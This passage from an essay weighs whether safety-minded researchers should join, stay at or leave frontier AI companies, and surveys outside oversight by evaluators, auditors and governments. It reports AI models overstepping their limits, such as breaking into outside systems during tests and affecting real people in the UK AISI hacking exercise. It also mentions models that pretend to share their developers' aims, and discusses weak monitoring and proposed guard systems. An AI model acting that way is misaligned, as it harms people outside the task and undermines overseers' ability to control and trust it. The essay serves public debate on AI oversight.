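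| Closeness to the harm | Usually some way off, but close for someone who approves a release | Close, since the new ability is what makes the model dangerous |
| Reversibility | Mixed, because some safety methods also make products more useful | Low, because an idea that makes training cheaper can spread to rivals |
| Part in the plan | Works within a plan that others made, and tries to change it | Carries out the plan, or helps to make it in a senior post |
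| Shared purpose | Wants the model to be safe, and may not want it built at all | Wants the more capable model, though not the catastrophe |

The safety researcher does better on most rows, but not on responsibility. Someone who understands the danger and helps anyway cannot plead ignorance, while an engineer who has never taken the risk seriously still can. A safety-minded person who takes a job making models more powerful in the hope of gaining influence also does badly under the scheme. They contribute as much as any colleague and know more about the danger, so only their different purpose counts in their favour.

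Lepora and Goodin also measure how central a contribution is. They weight each way the wrong might happen by its probability, then work out the share in which the contribution would be essential. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe: 10% by one route, 6% by a second and 4% by a third. If a researcher's method is essential only to the second route, its centrality is 6 divided by 20, or 30%. If a colleague had a 50% chance of finding the same method, the figure would fall to 15%. Being replaceable therefore reduces this part of the blame but doesn't change the researcher's knowledge or purpose.

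The formula measures only the blame that counts against a complicit act, so a good enough result can still justify the act. Aid workers had to decide whether to stay after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when men who had organised the killing controlled refugee camps in Zaire and lived off the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other sections stayed for most of another year to treat the sick. The French doctors could leave knowing that their patients still had some care. Similarly, a safety researcher does less harm by resigning from a strong team than by resigning as a team's last experienced member.

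### Voice and exit

People who have already joined have to decide whether to stay or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members or customers of a declining organisation can use voice, by complaining and pressing for change, or exit, by leaving. AI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* used voice, and those who resigned used exit.

Leaving and objecting can weaken each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to the roads, and the railways could rely on public money to replace the lost income. An AI company with plenty of investors could lose its most worried staff in the same way and face fewer objections afterwards. But managers also pay more attention to complaints from people who might leave. Hirschman thought loyalty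 was useful because it keeps people in place long enough to argue, provided that leaving remains a real possibility.

Exit works poorly against harms that reach everyone. Unlike a customer who stops buying from a bad bakery, a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in the world that its models may damage. Hirschman saw that such people have a reason to stay even when they are deeply unhappy, and that this reason seems to grow as the organisation gets worse, because the more harm it might do, the more it matters that someone decent stays to prevent the worst. Members who put off leaving therefore find it harder each year.

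An insider may become less useful as a company becomes more dangerous, because managers who have grown reckless probably listen less. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and an insider can remove one hundredth of that risk. Staying then removes 0.05 percentage points. If the company grows reckless and the risk rises to 20%, an insider who assumes their influence hasn't changed will expect staying to remove 0.2 points, four times as much as before. But if they can now remove only a thousandth of the risk, staying removes 0.02 points, less than it did at the start.

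### The officials who kept quiet about Vietnam

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist, worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, as the United States became more involved in the Vietnam War. In his 1968 article "How Could Vietnam Happen?", he blamed what he called the effectiveness trap for the silence of many officials who had doubts. An official's most valuable asset was a reputation for being effective, and opposing the policy too often or too loudly would use it up. So officials gave way on one decision to keep their influence for a later one, when they would face the same temptation. Even rich and famous men near the end of their careers kept silent to stay close to power.

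Officials who did speak up could become ineffective in another way. George Ball, a senior diplomat, argued against escalating the Vietnam War, and his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate, asking for his views at intervals and listening politely. This allowed Ball to feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues to feel that they had heard both sides, while the war continued to grow. President Johnson greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

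Staff at AI companies are much more outspoken, which counts against a simple comparison with Vietnam. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed parts of Jacob Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But Ball's experience suggests that a company could grow used to hearing from its own staff that its product may kill everyone. Anthropic later delayed its next model, which may be evidence against this.

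Thomson also noted that American officials who left government lost even a small chance to influence policy, because they had no equivalent of the back benches of Parliament, where a British minister who resigns can go on arguing. AI researchers in 2026 are better off in this respect, because independent evaluators and non-profit laboratories want to hire them.

### Rotblat and the reason that expired

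The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the work on the atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Germany from using its own and that the Allies would not use theirs either. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. That March, by his account, he was shocked to hear the project's head, General Leslie Groves, say at dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

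Late in the year, the leader of the British team told Rotblat that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and by Christmas he was on his way to Britain. Security officers suspected him of spying. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland.

In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat discussed the scientists who stayed. Many had joined, as he had, out of fear of Germany, but they found new reasons to stay. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would damage their careers. Few seem to have treated staying as a new decision, although ending the war with Japan was a serious aim, and a person could have weighed it carefully and decided to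 stay.

A safety-minded person can apply the same test by asking what fact would remove their reason for taking part. Sam Altman's stated reason in 2015 was that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. People who later argued for racing cited less careful American rivals, and then China. If a researcher joined to keep one careless company from leading, and that company accepts outside checks or falls far behind, the original reason no longer holds. A new rival may be a good reason to stay, but the researcher then has to ask whether they would join today for that reason alone.

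Rotblat's departure did not slow the bomb, which the project tested seven months later, and because he kept silent, nobody could follow his example. The scientists who stayed and objected had no more success in 1945. In July, Leo Szilard organised a petition at the project's Chicago laboratory urging restraint in using the bomb. About seventy scientists signed it, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Rotblat had far more influence later. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. He might not have become such a credible critic of nuclear weapons if he had stayed to finish the bomb.

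### Reasons to join or stay

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 despite his fears, for reasons that did not depend on trusting the company's plan. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and describes the best one he knows as a choice between getting lucky and getting AI systems to solve the problem. He also believes a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of the companies to try to build superintelligence.

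Carlsmith still thought he could help from inside. He supports efforts to hold back AI development, but argues that a delay is useful mainly because it gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, and someone has to do that research. Companies can also help bring about restraint by setting a standard for testing dangerous models, publishing credible evidence of danger, and supporting regulation. After years of writing about alignment at a distance, he wanted to see what happens when people put such ideas into practice, and to work with those most likely to do it. He also felt worse about the future when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic.

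Carlsmith does not think Anthropic should shut down alone, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race whatever its rivals do. He wishes he were more confident that it would. He wrote his account before he started, so it is a forecast of what he might achieve. He also wrote it before Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause and before the incidents of 2026.

Even Bengio, who urges safety-minded staff to leave, writes that "there are real reasons to continue". He grants that insiders have access, which matters a good deal while outsiders can see so little. If the most worried researchers all left before independent evaluators had proper access, the people best able to recognise a dangerous model could no longer examine it. Hubinger can make the same case for his own job. According to The Straits Times, he told the public, alongside his warnings, that the company is "trying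 its best" and that current models pose a low risk. A former employee would soon know too little about the newest models to judge their risk.

### Reasons to leave

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Because this work made the models more capable, he had a stronger reason to stop than a safety researcher would, according to the table above. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes and raced anyway. The Straits Times reported that he believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments step in or the companies slow down together. He had already moved to a more careful company once, and doing so again would not have met that objection, so he left the industry.

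His exit also led others to speak up, including Hubinger and Marks. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) records a surge of public attention to AI risk after his post. The heads of AI companies then drew more attention to it by calling for a slowdown. Williams could assume that nobody would notice what George did. But news of a resignation from a frontier AI company can reach millions of people, although the next one will probably attract less notice.

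Joe Benton had left for METR about a week before Coxon's announcement, for the narrower reason that he thought he could do more good there. He wants the world to control the pace of AI progress, and thinks even holding it at today's speed might be a win. He believes engineers could build the tools for this, but doubts politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might also break competition law. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible. Someone could accept all of this and still think other safety researchers should stay, since evaluators need informed people inside the companies to talk to. Benton had meant to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it at once, a small example of the self-reinforcing effects that Glover thought nobody could predict.

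David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October over how the company works and explained his reasons in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error", which becomes more dangerous as its models become more powerful. He praised his colleagues but thought they were rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

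Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). An employee can campaign to change a rule, but the person who writes the safety reports has little power over how fast the whole company works. Robinson also cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had cancelled Astra 6.1 a few days earlier, which is some evidence that it can stop. Robinson's reason for leaving applies only to OpenAI and would disappear if OpenAI changed.

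Bengio makes the broadest appeal in his letter of 8 October. He asks researchers to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards disaster, and tells those who truly prioritise safety to leave. He writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. After ChatGPT was released in 2022, he could no longer believe this and turned to reducing the risks. He suspects that others are now fooling themselves as he did.

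He also quotes a *Time* interview in which Coxon describes colleagues who have accepted the race as a fact and focus on making their own work as safe as possible. Bengio does not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it. His appeal is therefore a gamble that enough people would leave to slow the companies, or that those who left would achieve more at organisations such as his own LawZero. If governments will not act and the companies can replace the people who leave, the companies could lose their careful staff while the race continues unchanged.

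These reasons for leaving apply to different people. Coxon's reason should worry engineers who make models more capable, wherever they work. Benton's depends on having a better job to go to. A safety researcher at a company with a more careful culture could accept Robinson's criticism of OpenAI and still stay. Only Bengio's would lead nearly everyone to leave, and it requires the most confidence about what would happen after they left.

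### What to settle before joining

Most of the pressures that distort these decisions build up after a person joins. A person can guard against some of them by making arrangements beforehand, while they still have an outsider's view of the company.

People who write down the conditions under which they would leave are less likely to slip into the gradual acceptance that Arendt described, or to keep replacing one expired reason for staying with another. A useful condition includes something the person could observe and a date by which to check it. A safety researcher might decide to leave if the company releases a model against its own safety team's advice, or if after eighteen months the researcher cannot name one decision they changed. Carlsmith set one fairly definite condition. If the job prevents him from doing roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, he will treat that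 as a strong reason to leave. He also says he would leave if he came to think joining was a mistake, but that promise is weaker because a person who has slowly adopted the company's outlook may never think so.

No one can list every condition for staying in advance, and a rigid rule to leave when one is broken might force someone out just when they were most needed. When a condition is broken, it is better for them to decide again from the beginning whether to stay, and to leave unless they can justify staying.

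A promise to oneself is easy to rewrite, as Anthropic rewrote its own pledge to pause. The person can make that harder by giving outside advisers a copy of the conditions and agreeing to meet them every six months. The advisers guard against the influence of admired colleagues and the kind of self-deception that Bengio admits to. They should own no shares in the company, and at least one of them should think that nobody ought to work there. Carlsmith plans to keep in touch with people who hold a range of views, but he refuses to promise that his opinions will never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn that they are right. By asking which new fact changed the person's mind, advisers can help distinguish learning from gradually adopting colleagues' views. An employee cannot show them confidential test results, but can usually tell them whether a condition still holds.

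Financial independence helps employees avoid staying for the money while believing they are staying for the mission. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing that might value it at close to $2 trillion, so even a modest holding could be worth a fortune. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares may also lose money by persuading the company to be more cautious. Carlsmith intends to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave, and could bear a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares and of AI companies in general. Others could sell their shares as soon as the rules allow, or promise them to charity in advance.

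People who are free to speak are less likely to stay silent, as Thomson's officials did, or to leave so quietly that nobody learns from it, as Rotblat did. Carlsmith settled what he could say publicly before he started at Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some pressure, since people can hold back out of friendship or tiredness even when no rule stops them. He also said publicly where he disagrees with the company, so that nobody would take his move as an endorsement of everything it does.

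The terms for leaving also matter. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. A recruit can ask to see any exit agreement before accepting an offer, while the company is still trying to hire them, and can turn down a job whose terms would prevent them from explaining why they left.

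## Oversight from outside the project

Outsiders as well as employees can check a dangerous technology project, but the argument for joining one assumes that developers will build the technology without oversight if careful people stay away. Legislators can set rules for the project, evaluators can test its systems, and auditors can check whether it follows its own policies. Researchers elsewhere can try to build something safer, and the public can put pressure on the developers. These outsiders differ greatly in what they can find out and what they can make a developer do.

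| Outside check | What outsiders can find out | What they can compel | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and licensing | Whatever companies have to report or hand over | A fine, a delay or the withdrawal of a product | Political will, and officials who understand the technology |
| Independent evaluation | How a model behaves and, with deep access, how the company built it | Nothing directly | The company's permission, unless a law grants access |
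| Auditing | Whether a company follows its written rules | Nothing, unless a law or contract attaches penalties | Rules precise enough to check |
| Research on safer designs | Whether another way of building the technology works | Nothing | Money, computing power and someone willing to use the result |
| Public pressure | Only what companies disclose or staff leak | Nothing directly, though voters can change the law | News of what is going wrong |

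### A code for machines that nobody had built

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds compared three ways for a government to handle molecular manufacturing: ban it, confine it to secret military programmes, or regulate civilian research lightly. He rejected a ban for reasons close to Drexler's.

He thought military secrecy would make the technology more dangerous, because fewer people would look for its faults. Under American atomic law, some information about nuclear weapons is "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone discovers it. A small company with no government contracts once tried to patent an invention and learned that it contained such a secret. Its executives lost access to their own invention until officials had investigated and cleared them. Under such rules, an outside critic could break the law just by working out what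 was wrong with a government design.

Reynolds preferred the way the United States had handled biotechnology. The government made the rules that scientists had drawn up at Asilomar a condition of publicly funded research. Many private companies followed them voluntarily, and standard licensing contracts came to call for compliance. Reynolds called this "soft law" and thought it worked partly because colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss. Such rules depend on careful people in the laboratories, so they are only partly outside oversight. The example is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because the epidemics that early critics of gene splicing feared turned out not to be a real threat. It shows that light rules can let an industry grow, but not that they can contain a serious danger.

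In 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop to draft a similar code for nanotechnology. Under the resulting Foresight Guidelines, developers must not build replicators that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and must design any replicators they do build so that people can trace them and limit their spread. The drafters also suggested ways to enforce the code without a regulator. Insurers could offer discounts to developers that certified their compliance, and developers unwilling to regulate themselves would not get the most advanced forms of the technology.

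Nobody has built such a replicator, so no developer has had to choose between the guidelines and a profit. AI companies have faced that choice with their own safety policies, and four of the leading ones weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Reynolds saw another use for an early code. Congress tends to notice a technology during a media scare and legislate in a hurry, and he hoped people who had already thought about the subject would restrain lawmakers. He also warned that very strict laws can leave dangers unregulated. The law required American workplace safety officials to control toxic substances so stringently that they had regulated only ten of the many they suspected.

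### What governments can see and stop

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But an export-control order that the Commerce Department issued to Anthropic that month kept the company's two most advanced models off the market until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice. A company that fears a similar export-control order has a good reason to volunteer its next model for inspection.

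No other outsider has used so much power over a frontier AI company, but the public can hardly judge how well officials use it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so people outside the government cannot tell what would lead officials to block a model, or whether they are looking for signs that it might escape human control. Thirty days before release may also be too late, because a company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it, and a model can escape during testing even if it is never released.

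In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, published a troubling result. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The finding was important, but the institute's own test had caused the harm. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

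American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire an independent auditor. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In 2026 California's legislators took up independent audits in the separate bill that OpenAI supported.

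How much an audit law achieves depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the auditor can publish its findings, and what rules the auditor checks. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a useless rule.

Congress could also replace state laws with weaker ones. No federal law requires independent audits of frontier AI companies. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, would have overridden many state rules. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. The campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

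### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic is the most detailed public test of what independent evaluators can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment the company has missed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if those judgements were wrong.

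METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also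 thought the company's monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A risk that is low only because abilities are limited will not stay low if those abilities keep growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported a month later that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Evaluators may therefore find it hardest to give a warning when one is most needed.

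An outside evaluator can find poor reasoning by reading a company's own report, but if it can also test the model, it does not have to judge the company's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

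### What closer access changed

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into them.

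METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with this kind of access and published in November, again found that the risk from the July models was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

The public could not see most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to describe in general terms what was missing. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) gives an example of how much a public version can omit. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private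 report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. A safety-minded person who fears a race should take that seriously, since a full account of how one company doubled its speed could show its rivals how to do the same. But the redactions leave the public having to trust METR's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. This would also make it easier to spot an evaluator that was too friendly to the company paying it. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too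 early to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. This is a serious problem for auditing, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test, but nobody yet knows how to show that a model that passed it is safe.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

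METR's reviews are too critical to come from an evaluator trying to please the company, which answers part of this objection but not the point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. A legal right of access would change METR's position far more than any promise from the company.

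Outside access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March 2026 and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both attacks as near misses. Thieves who cannot break into a frontier company may try its evaluators instead. More oversight could therefore increase the risk of theft that worried Drexler, unless evaluators spend heavily on security.

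### A safer design from outside

Bengio is trying to replace the companies' approach as well as check it. LawZero, his Montreal non-profit, aims to build AI that will not scheme and "will respect human safety instructions". His proposed design, Scientist AI, is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate possible explanations for what it observes. Another would use those explanations to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true.

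Such a system could guard an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and would block it if that probability exceeded a set limit. Unlike an agent asked to police itself, the guard would have no goal it could advance by allowing a dangerous action.

The guard would have to understand what a frontier agent was planning, which might take a model almost as capable as the agent. LawZero's government funding of about $200 million is roughly one four-thousandth of Anthropic's spending commitments on computing power, though Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. Someone could also turn the guard into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Even if the design worked, companies would still have to choose to use it, including where it made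 their products slower or more restricted.

LawZero might therefore do the most good combined with regulation. Regulators cannot reasonably demand a safer method that does not exist. If a non-profit showed that a guard of this kind worked, regulators could require one, and companies could no longer say that nobody knew how to do better.

### What the public hears about

Voters and journalists can respond only to what they know. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems, it told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of "misaligned goals". It later backed away from that claim. Critics could argue about the letter only because the company had made the incidents public. Benton therefore wants the public to demand information about accidents, near misses and how fast models are improving.

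Public attention is also short-lived. Rules that require regular reports keep information coming after people lose interest in one scandal, and give campaigners a record to check the next scandal against.

### How insiders and outsiders need each other

Anthropic found one of its models' break-ins because it was preparing to share records with an outside organization, METR. In July its staff searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR could not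 have searched files it had never seen, but without its involvement Anthropic might not have gone back to them.

Careful insiders and outside evaluators can achieve more together than separately, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw. Insiders have a 60% chance of noticing it, but can then get the company to fix it only 30% of the time, so they succeed in 18% of cases. Evaluators with legal backing have only a 20% chance of noticing it, but can then get it fixed 80% of the time, so they succeed in 16%. If the groups work separately, the flaw gets fixed in 31% of cases. If insiders can pass what they find to the evaluators, at least one group notices the flaw 68% of the time, and the evaluators get it fixed in 54% of cases.

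Most of that gain disappears if insiders are afraid to talk. SB 53 protects some of them by barring companies from punishing employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can deal with it. This protection does not cover conversations with outside evaluators such as METR, so an insider who wants to warn one still depends on the employer's rules. Contact of this kind was part of OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak.

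Outside organisations also need people who have worked inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise among its requirements, including knowledge of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Frontier companies are among the few places where people can learn this on the newest systems. But former employees have friends at the company and perhaps shares in it, so the background that makes them good evaluators also gives grounds for suspicion. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but friendships are harder to regulate.

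### Dividing careful people between them

A project without careful insiders can still have some oversight. Officials have taken a frontier model off the market, and the UK institute caught Mythos 5 misbehaving from outside Anthropic. But much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from insiders' documents and their investigations of incidents. If every careful employee left, a regulator could still order a company to hand over its records, but the records might be worse and fewer people could explain them. This is a reason to keep some careful people inside, but not to send most of them there.

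In late 2026 the shortage of people working on safety looked worse outside the AI companies than inside them. METR had six people inside Anthropic, while Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects in one reorganisation. One more capable evaluator would have increased METR's team there by a sixth. An extra researcher would have made much less difference to Anthropic's safety staff, unless they had a rare skill or a say over releases. At a company with hardly any safety staff and no outside evaluators, the first careful employee might matter more, if managers would listen.

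A law that gave evaluators permanent access and let them publish their evidence would strengthen the case for working outside, since they could act on their findings without the company's permission. It would also make the remaining insiders more useful, because a manager who ignored their warnings might have to explain why to someone outside the company. If companies withdrew access, or redacted so much that evaluators couldn't support their conclusions, careful insiders would again be almost the only people who could see a danger in time. The same would be true if the greatest risk came from models used only inside companies while governments still inspected only models about to go on sale.
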